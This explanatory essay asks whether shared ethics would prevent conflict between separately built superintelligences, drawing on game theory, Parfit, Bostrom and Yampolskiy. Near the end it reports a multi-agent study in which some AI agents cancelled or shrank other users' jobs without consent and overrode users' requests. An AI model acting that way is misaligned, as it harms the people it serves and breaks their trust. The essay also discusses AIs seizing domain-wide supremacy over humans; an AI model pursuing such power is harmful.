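# Whether shared values would prevent conflict between independently developed superintelligences

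## The claim and its terms

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. Many leading AI companies say they want to build one in the coming decade, according to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, an October 2025 public petition against rushing to do so. If more than one company succeeds, there could be several superintelligences with different makers, different training and possibly different values. Whether they would fight each other is a question of both ethics and strategy, and one short argument would settle much of it if it is sound.

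The argument starts with two superintelligences, built separately, that each come to control a domain with no rival inside it. Such an unrivalled power is usually called a singleton. According to the argument, if the two singletons reach the same ethical conclusions, they have nothing to fight over. If they don't, they will come into conflict, but so would any two powerful parties with the same disagreement, whether or not either of them ruled alone. The singletons therefore don't cause a conflict in either case that would otherwise have been absent.

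### The form of the argument

Logicians call this a dilemma: two cases that together cover every possibility, with a conditional premise for each.

- **The agreement premise.** If two singletons agree on ethics, there is no conflict between them.
- **The disagreement premise.** If they disagree on ethics, there is conflict, and there would be conflict without singletons too.

"Without singletons" here means a world in which each domain contains many independent powers, none of which can overrule the rest. If both premises hold, singletons add nothing to the risk of conflict.

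Let *d* be the chance that the two sides disagree. Under the premises, if there are singletons, the chance of conflict is exactly *d*, because disagreement always leads to conflict and agreement never does. Without singletons, the chance is at least *d*. It could be higher, because the premise that agreement prevents conflict applies only to singletons, and many small powers might quarrel even if they share an ethics. So even if the argument is sound, singletons could make the world more peaceful.

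It also needs an assumption that the two premises leave out, that *d* is the same in both worlds. Suppose rule by a single mind fixes a domain's values early, and this raises the chance of disagreement from 0.3 to 0.5. Both premises could still be true, but the chance of conflict would be 0.5 under singletons and perhaps 0.3 without them.

The word "agree" also causes a problem, because agreement can be partial. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on whether future people will come to share an accurate view of the good, describes two moral outlooks, each with a ranked list of improvements to the world. Both lists might begin with ending curable diseases and extreme poverty, but eventually the shared items run out, and the best future on one outlook rules out the best future on the other. The dilemma's two cases cover every possibility only if partial agreement like this counts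 as either agreement or disagreement, and disagreement is the more natural reading. The disagreement premise is then a strong claim, because it implies conflict even between minds that differ only about the last few items on a long list.

Even a sound version would not address some worries about singletons. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, points out that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it, and that danger exists even without a second singleton. Someone could also accept the dilemma and still prefer a world of many powers. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated that preference in 2008, in posts such as *Singletons Rule OK*.

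Yudkowsky had earlier made a similar argument about a different danger. In a 2004 mailing-list message, *Re: One or more AIs??*, he replied to a correspondent who wanted several AIs to check one another's mistakes. He answered that getting AIs to treat humans humanely is much the same problem for a thousand AIs as for one. If none of them values sentient life, they may negotiate a peace among themselves, but they have no reason to extend it to people. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) had already stated the general rule that you cannot do with two AIs what you cannot do with one. He argued that groups of humans are often more trustworthy than individuals because an outsider can catch the errors that a person rationalises away, and he saw no reason to expect every possible mind to share this weakness. Like the dilemma, these arguments make the outcome depend on the AIs' values and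 not on how many AIs rule. But they concern how AIs would treat people, which is a separate matter from how AIs would treat each other, and one of his own examples, discussed below, counts against the disagreement premise.

### Superintelligence and singleton

*How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a late-1990s paper by Bostrom, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the most capable humans in almost every area, among them social skills, creativity in science and "general wisdom". The 2025 petition uses a similar definition, the ability to outperform all humans significantly on essentially all cognitive tasks. Neither definition specifies what such a mind would want. However, a reader who takes "general wisdom" to include correct moral motives will conclude that superintelligences agree on ethics by definition, which assumes part of the claim under examination. It is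 safer to read "wisdom" as a kind of performance, such as giving good advice.

Bostrom uses "singleton", a set theory term for a set with one member, to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The concept is broader than world government and includes a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom says a singleton could also form through a convergence of values among all advanced individuals or cultures. A singleton may contain many different agents with their own goals, and a superintelligent one might do little more than guarantee security in the background.

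The dilemma is simplest for the machine, because it makes sense to ask what ethical conclusions a single mind has reached. It is less clear whose conclusions would count in a world republic. Some doubt that even a single mind can be unified in the required way. *God Hates Singletons* (2023), an essay in the magazine Palladium, argues that minds and political bodies always contain division and instability.

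The phrase "two singletons" fits the argument badly if taken strictly. Bostrom allows many singletons in one universe, but only if they are too far apart to affect one another. A singleton must be able to prevent all threats to its supremacy, which it cannot do if another power can threaten it. A government of the whole Earth would therefore not qualify while independent space colonies lay within reach. Two singletons in this sense can never fight, however bitterly they would disagree if they met, so the agreement premise is trivially true and the disagreement premise is false.

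The argument therefore requires a looser reading of "singleton". The word could apply within a domain, so that each superintelligence is supreme on its own planet but the two planets are within reach of each other. Others use it in roughly this way; Palladium refers to a singleton scenario "even just on one planet or in one sphere of influence". More loosely still, it could cover two dominant AIs on the same Earth. That is probably closer to what rival companies or states would produce, but it changes the strategic problem, because the AIs would depend on the same land and power stations and neither would start with a secure domain. On separate planets, each would start with territory of its own, and distance would provide a natural border. The planetary case is therefore a better test of whether values alone could cause or prevent a war, since crowding would contribute less to any conflict.

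### What counts as conflict

People use "conflict" for at least three different things, and the disagreement premise looks much better on some of these meanings than on others.

Disagreement in judgement means that two parties give different answers to the same question. Yudkowsky imagines a planet where the side of the road to drive on is a violently political issue, fought over by the Dexters and the Sinisters. Both want as few traffic accidents as possible, but the Dexters believe that driving on the right achieves this and the Sinisters believe that driving on the left does. This is a testable question, so a good enough study could end the dispute without either party giving up anything it cares about. A fair amount of real moral argument may be like this. Forethought gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences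 from it.

Opposed interests are another matter, since here the parties rank the outcomes themselves differently. Two AIs might agree on every fact about the solar system and still want to do different things with it. Yudkowsky describes one AI that cares only about paperclips and another that cares only about staples. No study will reconcile them, because every tonne of metal that becomes staples is lost to paperclips. Yet he does not expect them to fight. If they are about equally strong, he suggests, they might split the solar system between them, since both prefer that to the damage of hostilities. (The humans in the story do badly, because both AIs gain by dividing up whatever people were using.)

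Costly conflict is an outcome that is worse for every party than some other outcome they could have reached. This definition follows Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay on why highly capable AIs might still fight wars that none of them wanted. War is one example, but an arms race can also qualify because, as Bostrom notes, it consumes resources even if no fighting follows. The definition counts only harm to the parties, so a bargain that ruins bystanders is not a costly conflict. It also excludes a war that one side prefers to every alternative. Clifton mentions pure spite, where an agent acts as though its goal were to minimise what the other values, but thinks such extreme cases are unlikely on their face.

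If "conflict" means disagreement in judgement, the disagreement premise is close to a tautology. If it means opposed interests, the premise is plausible, at least where both minds act on their ethics and want some of the same resources. But the premise needs a separate argument if it means destructive conflict, which is the kind worth fearing, because the paperclip and staple AIs have values about as different as values can be and still reach a settlement.

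### Degrees of agreement

Value convergence means that minds with different origins come to hold the same final values, which are the things they want for their own sake. "Agreeing on ethics" can mean something weaker or stronger than this.

The weakest version of shared values is shared moral beliefs. Two minds might agree on every question about what is good, yet one of them might have no interest in acting on the answers. Humans often hold moral beliefs without acting on them. Forethought asks the reader to imagine buying a partner a birthday present while suspecting that countless years of ethical reflection would favor spending the money on someone else. Most people would presumably buy the present. The essay therefore treats motivation to promote the good as a separate requirement from an accurate understanding of it.

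Sharing aims is a stronger condition, under which both minds act to bring about the same outcomes, in the same order of preference. The accuracy of their ethics, which matters a great deal to Forethought, is irrelevant to this condition. Two AIs that had converged on the same mistaken ethics, and acted on it, would have as little to fight over as two that had found the right one.

Two AIs with the same aims might still arm against each other if neither could tell what the other wanted. A third degree of shared values therefore adds mutual knowledge, so that each AI knows that the other shares its aims, and knows that the other knows this too. Even this may not rule out fighting. The forum post *Do agents with (mutually known) identical utility functions but irreconcilable knowledge sometimes fight?* raises the possibility that specialists who serve a common goal, but cannot follow each other's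 expertise, might still try to impose their own way where their fields overlap.

The agreement premise sounds most convincing when one imagines the third degree. The words "agree on ethics" promise only the first.

### Utilities, payoff tables and equilibrium

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes these distinctions precise. It describes an agent by a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes. When the agent is unsure what will happen, it calculates the expected utility of each choice by multiplying each possible outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results. A rational agent, in this sense, picks the choice with the highest expected utility.

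Suppose two AIs, A and B, each rule a planet, and an unclaimed moon lies between them. Each gives the whole moon a utility of 10, half of it 5 and none of it 0. Each must decide whether to share the moon or seize it, without seeing the other's decision. If only one seizes it, that one gets the whole moon. If both try to seize it, they fight. Each has an even chance of winning, and fighting lowers each one's utility by 3, win or lose. Each one's expected utility from a fight is therefore ½ × (10 − 3) + ½ × (0 − 3) = 2. A payoff table shows these outcomes, with A's utility first in each cell and B's second.

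| | B shares | B seizes |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 5, 5 | 0, 10 |
| **A seizes** | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B shares, A gets 10 by seizing and 5 by sharing. If B seizes, A gets 2 by seizing and 0 by sharing. Seizing is therefore A's best response either way, and by symmetry B's too. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. This game has exactly one, in which both seize. Both would have been better off if they had both shared, at 5 each, so the equilibrium is a costly conflict. It is still a costly conflict after the battle, because the winner ends with 7 and the loser with −3, and both would have done better if the same winner had taken the moon unopposed, leaving them at 10 and 0.

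This pattern is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Clifton uses as the classic case of agents who would like to commit to peace but cannot. The agents need not be selfish. For example, A might want the moon for hospitals and B might want it for temples. Each number measures only how much an outcome matters to that agent, so A's 10 cannot be compared with B's 10.

Small changes in the numbers can alter the game. Suppose fighting lowers each side's utility by 6 instead of 3, so that the expected utility of a fight falls to −1. If B seizes, A now does better by sharing, which gives it 0, than by fighting. This game is called Chicken. It has two equilibria in which the players make definite choices, and in each of them one AI seizes while the other shares. Each AI would prefer to be the one that seizes, but the payoffs don't determine which one will. If A thinks B will share with probability *p*,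 seizing has an expected utility of 10*p* − (1 − *p*) and sharing has 5*p*, so A should seize whenever *p* is above one in six. If each AI thinks the other is that likely to share, both will seize and they will fight, although a fight is not an equilibrium of this game. Clifton calls such an outcome miscoordination. More intelligence would help the two AIs only if it improved their forecasts of each other or gave them another option, such as making a promise they could not break.

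## Why identical aims would leave nothing to fight over

The agreement premise is strongest when the two superintelligences have the same utility function over states of the whole world. They then rank all outcomes, and all gambles between outcomes, the same way. Neither cares which AI brings about an outcome or survives to see it. An aim of this kind, such as "as little suffering as possible", is a common aim because it ranks outcomes the same way whoever holds it. "Protect my own people" is not a common aim, since two AIs could both hold it and want different things.

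### The proof

Game theorists call this situation a common-payoff game, in which all players always receive the same payoff. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two self-driving taxis, Auto and Mobile. One group of passengers wants to go home and another wants to go to work, and the payoff is in effect the number of groups that arrive. Auto has a permit only for the workplace and Mobile only for the residential area. If Auto drives to the workplace and Mobile to the residential area, both score 2. If either switches destination while the other doesn't, both score 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

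To prove this in general, let *U*(*a*, *b*) be the common expected utility when A follows plan *a* and B follows plan *b*, and let (*a\**, *b\**) be an available pair of plans with the highest *U*. If A switches to another plan *a* while B keeps to *b\**, the new pair (*a*, *b\**) is also available, so *U*(*a*, *b\**) cannot exceed *U*(*a\**, *b\**) and A gains nothing. The same is true for B, so the best joint plan is a Nash equilibrium. Emmons and colleagues call this point obvious and credit it to Marschak and Radner's 1972 work on the economic theory of teams.

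Choosing between plans at random would not help either. Chu and Halpern (2001), in *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games with Common Payoffs*, note that a randomised plan's payoff is an average of the payoffs of definite plans, so it can't be higher than the best of them. They also note that the best plan is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other plan would make one player better off without making another worse off. The best plan therefore can't be a conflict that leaves the players worse off than another plan would.

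Each domain might contain millions of copies or subordinate AIs, so it also matters whether a group of them could gain by breaking away together. A lemma in *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) shows that if all players have equivalent utilities, the plans that withstand breakaway groups are exactly those with the highest payoff.

A common aim changes the outcome of the moon game from the previous section. Suppose the moon serves that aim equally well in either AI's hands, so that every peaceful outcome has a utility of 10 for both, and a fight lowers this to 7. If B tries to seize the moon, A gets 10 by letting B take it and 7 by fighting, so fighting, which was the only equilibrium of the original game, is no longer an equilibrium.

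The original game was a Prisoner's Dilemma, which needs players who disagree about outcomes. In Yudkowsky's essay *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, the players are humans and an AI that wants only paperclips, and they are in dispute over a substance that can cure a disease. If the humans defect while the AI cooperates, three billion people recover and there are no new paperclips. If both cooperate, a billion of those people die and there are two more paperclips. The humans much prefer the first outcome and the AI prefers the second. If a second paperclip maximiser replaced the humans, both players would rank the outcomes by the number of paperclips alone. They would both prefer the outcome with the most, even if one of them had to defect to bring it about, so there would be no dilemma.

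The proof shows that a best plan exists, but finding it may be hard. Suppose each AI makes one choice between two actions after observing one of 100 possible facts about the world. Each then has 2¹⁰⁰ strategies, since a strategy must specify an action for every fact the AI might observe. Chu and Halpern proved that finding the best joint strategy in games like this is NP-complete, which means that any method that always found it quickly could also be used to solve a huge class of other hard problems quickly. Even superintelligences might therefore settle for a good plan instead of the best one.

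Agents with identical aims can settle on a plan that wastes opportunities without coming into conflict over it. Emmons and colleagues studied symmetric plans, in which interchangeable players all follow the same strategy. They proved that if no small change to the shared strategy would raise the common payoff, then no single player can gain by departing from it, even by a large change. Several players might still do better by changing together in different ways, but no individual has a reason to break the plan alone.

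### Resources, threats and secrets

Powers usually fight over resources. Suppose two AIs, A and B, both want there to be as many paperclips as possible and do not care who makes them. Each holds 50 units of matter. A can make 2 clips from a unit, and B can make 3. Five of A's units are the hardware it runs on, while B's hardware is not part of its 50.

| Course of events | Matter turned into clips | Total clips |
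|---|---|---|
| Each AI works its own matter | 45 units by A, 50 by B | 240 |
| A hands over everything except its hardware | 95 units by B | 285 |
| A hands over everything, including its hardware | 100 units by B | 300 |
| A conquers B without any losses | 95 units by A | 190 |
| B conquers A, and the war destroys 10 units | 90 units by B | 270 |

A and B rank these five rows identically. The worst row for A is its own bloodless victory, because that puts all the matter in the hands of the less efficient producer. Both AIs would prefer a conquest by B that used few resources to the status quo, but B has no need to conquer anything, since A does better by giving its matter to B. The best row requires A to let B dismantle it, which gives A more of what it wants than any other row.

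This sounds strange because humans usually value survival for its own sake. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an AI need not. Most goals give an agent a reason to survive, but only because it can then keep working towards the goal. Here A's hardware is worth 15 clips to B, so A should survive only if doing so would add more than 15 clips to the total, perhaps because A could give B advice.

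Distance affects whether A should send its matter to B, but it gives them no reason to fight. If the AIs are on different planets and a fraction *f* of the matter is lost in transit, each unit that A sends yields 3(1 − *f*) clips instead of the 2 that A could make at home. Sending it is worthwhile only if *f* is below one third. Above that, A keeps its matter and B has no objection. Two AIs with the same aim could therefore hold separate territories indefinitely without either needing to guard the border.

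Threats also lose their purpose. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) describes the typical threat as a commitment to do something that the threatener would have no incentive to do when the time came, such as ramming a car that fails to give way. The threatener hopes that the prospect of mutual harm will deter the other party. But if A and B have the same aim and the same beliefs, A will want to stop B only when B has made a mistake, and A can then point it out. Threatening to destroy 50 clips would not help correct the mistake, and if A carried out the threat, it would lose the same 50 clips as B. Schelling says that deterrence does not apply where interests coincide completely. He also says that an agreement requires a binding promise whenever it leaves someone an incentive to cheat, and the best plan under a common aim leaves no such incentive.

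Secrecy is more complicated, because in many strategic situations knowing more can make a party worse off. For example, someone who cannot receive a blackmailer's message is harder to blackmail. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) identifies a class of games in which extra information benefits every player, namely those where only one combination of payoffs is Pareto optimal once the players have the information. Common-payoff games belong to this class because the highest payoff is the best for everyone.

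Suppose only A knows which of two sites holds ore, and B can dig at only one. The ore is enough for 60 paperclips. If A says nothing, B has an even chance of choosing correctly, so the expected yield is 30 clips. If A tells B where to dig, the yield is 60. A rival with other plans for the ore might keep quiet or lie, but a fellow paperclip maximiser would have no reason to, because it would lose exactly what B lost. Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010), in *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests*, point out that signals about the world can also help players to correlate their actions.

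### One agency or two

Two AIs that share everything they know and accept being dismantled when it serves their common aim begin to look like one agent in two places. In the 2004 message *One or more AIs??*, Yudkowsky suggests that the sharp line between individuals and groups is peculiar to humans, whose minds cannot merge and whose goals often refer to themselves. Bostrom makes a similar suggestion about software agents that can copy themselves, switch bodies and swap memories. He says that for some purposes it might be better to tell such agents apart by their final values than by their bodies or personalities.

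In Bostrom's account of singletons, if all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values, those values and everyone who embraces them count as an "agency" in a broad sense. That agency would be a singleton because it would be the only one at the highest level. On this view, two superintelligences that converge on the same values are parts of the same singleton.

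This risks making the agreement premise true by definition. If agreement turns two singletons into one, a pair of singletons that agree can never exist, so no such pair can fight. But counting the two AIs as one agency wouldn't prevent a war between them. If they shared all their values and still fired on each other through some misunderstanding, the harm would be the same whether we called them one agency or two.

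The definition also assumes more than shared values. Bostrom says that every possible singleton can solve global coordination problems, and a singleton must be able to prevent internal threats to its supremacy. A scattered population with identical values might be unable to do either, for example if its members could not communicate. So either shared values are enough to make a singleton, in which case some singletons cannot coordinate, or a singleton must also be able to coordinate, in which case shared values are not enough.

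Bostrom's own essay supports the further condition. He describes a singleton that arises from the universal spread of a moral code, provided the code is prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour effectively across world society. The same proviso seems just as necessary for the convergence of values, though he doesn't attach it there. With it, the agreement premise is no longer true by definition, because someone has to show that AIs with the same values would manage to act together.

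### Convergence on one architecture

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, also reaches a singleton, but through convergence in design. He considers software that repeatedly rewrites itself and gets better at doing so. If intelligence has an upper limit, he argues, such systems will all eventually reach it, whatever their origins. They will then shorten their source code to run faster, until each finds the smallest program with that level of ability. If only one such program exists, they will all end up running it. Yampolskiy expects it to resemble AIXI, a theoretical agent that would make purely rational decisions in any situation but would need infinite computing power.

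He infers that the outcome would be a singleton. He also speculates that converged systems could cooperate across cosmological distances, where no message could arrive in time to be useful. Each would realise that the other was the same agent, and could predict its behaviour by simulating it perfectly.

Yampolskiy calls the conjecture an intuition and lists several ways it could fail. Intelligence might have no upper limit, several programs of the greatest ability might tie for the shortest, or the systems might specialise in different environments. The conjecture has other weaknesses. Short programs are often slow. A search through every possible program takes few lines to write, but Yampolskiy says it is not feasible in practice. An AI looking for the smallest program of a given ability would also have to test candidates for that ability, and he cites a theorem that no general test can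 do this for arbitrary programs. An AI's simulation of its distant twin might also be wrong, because two copies of a program behave differently if they receive different inputs, and the AI would know little about what its twin had observed.

The difference that matters most for conflict, though, is between sharing an architecture and sharing a goal. An AIXI-like agent pursues whatever reward its designers connect it to, so two copies with different rewards would want different things. Bostrom observes that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had nearly identical neural architecture but different interests. He generalises this in his orthogonality thesis, which states that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He adds that an agent usually has reason to protect its final goals from change, since it is more likely to achieve them if it still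 has them later. Yampolskiy likewise describes a self-improving system as one that builds a successor better at achieving the same goals. If so, two AIs could become alike in every other way through self-improvement and still have different goals.

Bostrom does mention one opposing pressure, which is that an agent might discard part of its utility function if storing that part took more resources than its likely influence justified. But this would remove only the parts with little influence on what the agent does, so paperclips would remain central to a paperclip maximiser. Yampolskiy gives no separate reason to expect the goals to match. His conjecture, if correct, would help two AIs predict each other but would not give them a common aim.

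### What the proof assumes

The proof that the best joint plan is an equilibrium is sound, but it gives two real superintelligences a reason to avoid conflict only if four conditions hold.

- They have a common aim. The proof uses a single function *U* for both AIs, and moral agreement does not guarantee that there is one.
- They have the same beliefs. *U* is an expected utility, so it depends on probabilities as well as aims. Chu and Halpern build this into their model by giving all the players one probability distribution over possible worlds. If A and B assigned different probabilities, the best plan by A's calculation might not be the best by B's.
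- They know that they agree. A cannot gain by departing from *a\** as long as B keeps to *b\**, but A has little reason to rely on B without knowing what B wants and believes. B is in the same position with regard to A.
- They have a way to pick one plan. Several plans may tie for the best, and if A follows one while B follows another, the result can be bad for both. Schelling says that his theory of strategy has nothing left to study at the cooperative extreme only if there is no conflict and also "no problem in identifying and reaching common goals".

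## Agreeing on ethics while pursuing different aims

Francis I of France and the Emperor Charles V spent much of the early sixteenth century fighting over Italy. In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant recalls that Francis supposedly pledged, "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also." Both men wanted Milan, and Kant uses the example to argue against treating the pursuit of happiness as a moral law. Everyone wants to be happy, but each person wants his own happiness, so people who follow this rule have different aims, which are compatible only by accident.

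The two rulers wanted Milan for selfish reasons, but a shared moral principle could have led to the same conflict. If both had sincerely believed that a ruler ought to secure the lands his dynasty has a claim to, they would have agreed on ethics and still marched on Milan. The proof for identical aims therefore applies to two AIs with the same ethics only if those ethics give them the same aim.

### Common and agent-relative aims

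The philosopher Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, sorts moral theories by the aims they give their followers. An agent-neutral theory gives everyone common aims, and an agent-relative theory gives different people different aims. He also separates aims about what happens from aims about what people do, which makes four kinds. His examples are roughly these:

| | About what happens | About what people do |
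|---|---|---|
| **Common** | that children do not starve | that children receive care from their own parents |
| **Agent-relative** | that my children do not starve | that I care for my children |

An aim can mention a special relationship and still be a common aim. Someone without children could promote the aim that children receive care from their own parents, for example by lending money to a struggling family. Similarly, "that each nation's AI protects that nation" is a common aim, and an AI that held it might leave its own nation exposed if this helped two other AIs protect theirs. An AI with the aim "that I protect my nation" would not do this.

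Most people's morality is partly agent-relative. According to common sense, we have extra duties to certain people, including friends, family, colleagues, fellow citizens and those we have made promises to (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Special Obligations*, 2002). Parfit calls this outlook common-sense morality and notes that the priority it gives these people has limits. A parent should not save their own child from a bruise if they could save a stranger's life instead. But even a moderate priority can cause conflict between people who share this morality.

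### Two parents with the same morality

Parfit imagines two parents, A and B, who cannot communicate. Each can either benefit their own child or give the other's child a somewhat larger benefit. Parfit only ranks the outcomes, but numbers make the case easier to follow. Suppose each parent can add 1 to their own child's welfare or 2 to the other child's. The table lists the welfare of A's child first, then that of B's child.

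| | B helps B's child | B helps A's child |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps A's child** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **A helps B's child** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

If each parent ought to do what is best for their own child, A should help A's child whatever B does, since that child then gets 1 instead of 0, or 3 instead of 2. The same reasoning applies to B, so each child gets 1 when each could have had 2. Neither parent is selfish or misinformed. They hold the same ethics and follow it perfectly, but by the standard of that ethics both do worse than if both had disobeyed it.

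Parfit calls a theory "directly collectively self-defeating" when, as here, everyone's success in following it causes the aims it gives each person to be achieved less well than if nobody had followed it. In another of his cases, where the stakes are much higher than in the table, two strangers each have four children in mortal danger, and each can save either one of their own or three of the other's. Two children live if both strangers save their own, but six live if both save the other's.

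Parfit doubts that two-person cases of this kind are common, because they require that neither party's choice affect the other's. Parents who expect to meet again can return favours or withhold them. But he thinks many-person cases are very common. For instance, each of many poor fishermen feeds his children slightly better if he doesn't limit his catch, but if none of them limits his catch, all the children go hungrier. Two singletons that watched each other closely for centuries would therefore be in a better position than a crowd of small powers. The main exception would be secret actions, such as the hidden weapons programmes Parfit mentions, where each nation must decide before it learns what the other has decided.

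### Revising common-sense morality

Parfit concludes that common-sense morality needs revision. He proposes that whenever it is self-defeating in this way, we should all ideally do whatever causes the moral aims of each to be better achieved. In the table, both parents would help the other's child. Since some people may not cooperate, he adds a practical rule that you should cooperate if you believe that at least *k* people will do so. *k* is the smallest number of cooperators whose own children all do better than they would if nobody cooperated. With two parents, *k* is 2, because a lone cooperator's child gets 0. A should therefore help B's child only if A expects B to help A's child.

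His reason is that morality is about how we should all act, so a morality is flawed if it fails by its own standard when everyone succeeds in following it. A theory of self-interest is meant only to guide individuals, not groups. Parfit adds that common-sense morality already comes close to his revision. If the parents could talk, each could do best for their own child by exchanging promises to help the other's, and common-sense morality would then require them to keep those promises. Two AIs that could communicate and trust each other's word could solve the problem in the same way.

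Several philosophers have replied that no revision is necessary. Gruzalski (1986), in *Parfit's unified theory of morality*, argues that the charge of self-defeat doesn't apply to much of common-sense morality, because it concerns rights, rule-following or comparative goods. Hammerton (2020), in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*, defends the revision but reports that Parfit made a significant concession to such critics in 1986.

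Comparative goods may defend common-sense morality against the charge that it defeats its own aims, but they make peace between its followers harder. The value of a comparative good, such as a place near the front of a queue, depends on how your share compares with other people's. If a parent's duty were only to put their child ahead of the other child, a move from 1 each to 2 each would achieve nothing, so the parents would not defeat their own aims by refusing to cooperate. But one child could get ahead only if the other fell behind. Two AIs that each wanted their own nation to be the stronger would be in the same position, and no arrangement could give both more of what they wanted.

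Rights offer more hope, because an AI that refused on principle to violate anyone's rights might leave its neighbour alone even if it wanted the neighbour's territory. Shared ethics could then keep the peace without a common aim, as long as the two AIs also agreed on who had a right to what. But duties not to do wrong can themselves be agent-relative. Hammerton discusses a case, devised by the philosophers Forcehimes and Semrau, in which Charlie and Debbie will each kill three children unless they receive treatment. Each has a drug that can either reduce their own killings by one or reduce the other's by two. If each tries to minimise their own killings, both treat themselves and kill two children each. If each treats the other, they kill one each. So even "do not kill" can have the same structure as the parents' case when each agent is concerned only with its own conduct.

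The proposed revision also leaves some conflicts unresolved. It applies only where cooperation would achieve more of each party's own moral aims. It could therefore have directed Francis and Charles towards a settlement that both preferred to war, but it could not have determined which of them should have Milan. Parfit describes a simpler revision that could, on which everyone tries to achieve everyone's moral aims. His argument doesn't extend to that version, because some people would do worse under it by the standards of their original morality.

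### AIs that serve different principals

Suppose two companies each train a superintelligence to follow the rule "serve your principal", where a principal is the person, company or state on whose behalf an AI acts. The AIs would agree on every question about how an AI ought to behave, but if their principals both wanted the same river, each AI would try to get it for its own principal. Using copies of a single AI would not help, since the copies would still have different principals.

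Parfit makes this point about lawyers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners get ten years each if both confess and two years each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets twelve years. If their lawyers make the choice instead, and each puts their own client first, both choose confession and each client serves ten years instead of two. Parfit says it makes no difference whether people give priority to themselves or to others. He extends the point to governments. Most believe they ought to put their own citizens first, but if they all do so, they can leave all their citizens worse off.

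An AI that inherits its principal's quarrel also inherits the principal's reasons to settle it, just as a good lawyer often advises a client not to go to court. AIs that share the rule "serve your principal" therefore won't necessarily fight. But whether they do depends on their principals' interests, and the AIs' moral agreement does little to make peace more likely.

Present AI systems provide some evidence about this. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied AI agents serving several people who share something scarce. It compared a single coordinator acting for every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could usually message each other. The agents in a team ran on the same model, so they had the same training and differed mainly in whom they served. The experiment covered 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models,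 usually with 20 runs of each scenario for each arrangement.

- **A computing budget.** Between 4 and 16 researchers each ask an agent to run jobs overnight, and the shared budget is too small for all of them.
- **A software release.** Four programmers each want a bug fix included before a deadline, but there is time to test and include only some of the fixes.
- **A clinic.** Urgent patients contact a clinic that is fully booked, so fitting one in means moving a routine patient to another time.
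- **Group bookings.** Between 4 and 16 people share a food order or a trip, and one of them makes a particular request, such as having only a side dish.

The table gives the results for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 first and Claude Sonnet 5 second.

| Setting | Measure | One coordinator | Separate agents with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
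| Software release | Value of included fixes, as a share of the best possible | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and routine patient rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |
| Group bookings | Final order or booking honours the request | About twice the teams' rate | About half the coordinator's rate |

Without messages, the teams in the computing setting fell to 7% and 2% of the best possible value.

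Some agents acted against one another's users. In the computing setting, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. In the group bookings, between 65% and 77% of team runs included at least one edit that went against the user's special request. Runs with unconsented interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so at least some of it may have served the group at one user's expense, and it is hard to attribute all of it to hostility on behalf of an agent's own user.

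Neglect explains more of the shortfall than rivalry does. As teams in the computing setting grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group bookings, somebody nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the final order, but that agent had the message in view only 47% to 67% of the time when ordering. Paliskara and colleagues also closed much of the gap without changing whom the agents served. In the clinic, three extra instructions about booking raised the Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95% and the Sonnet 5 teams from 65% to 92%, well above what their coordinators scored. In the computing setting, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator when they had a leader instructed to rank jobs by value.

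The experiment has no teams of separate agents that all serve one user, so it doesn't isolate the effect of having different principals. Such teams might also leave messages unread. The experiment still shows that identical training doesn't make separate agents act as one, even when their users' requests conflict only mildly and leave room for compromise. The results may be worse when goals are incompatible. Paliskara and colleagues cite research by Anthropic in which agents with incompatible goals readily escalated into a turf war.

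Similarity can even make agents worse off. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 GPT agents a routing tip. Adding a one-sentence warning that others might follow the tip made the agents crowd onto one road. Their average journey rose from 64 minutes to 95, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone.

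### States with a shared creed

States are an older example of parties that hold the same doctrine but act for different people. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), the political scientist Stephen Walt argues that some ideologies divide the governments that accept them. If an ideology calls for one movement under a single authoritative leadership, every government that bases its legitimacy on it must agree that there should be one leader, but all except the leader's own government stand to lose their independence. Monarchies and liberal democracies don't have this problem, because a government's right to rule its own country gives it no claim to rule others. Walt's main examples of divisive ideologies are international communism and the movement for a single Arab state.

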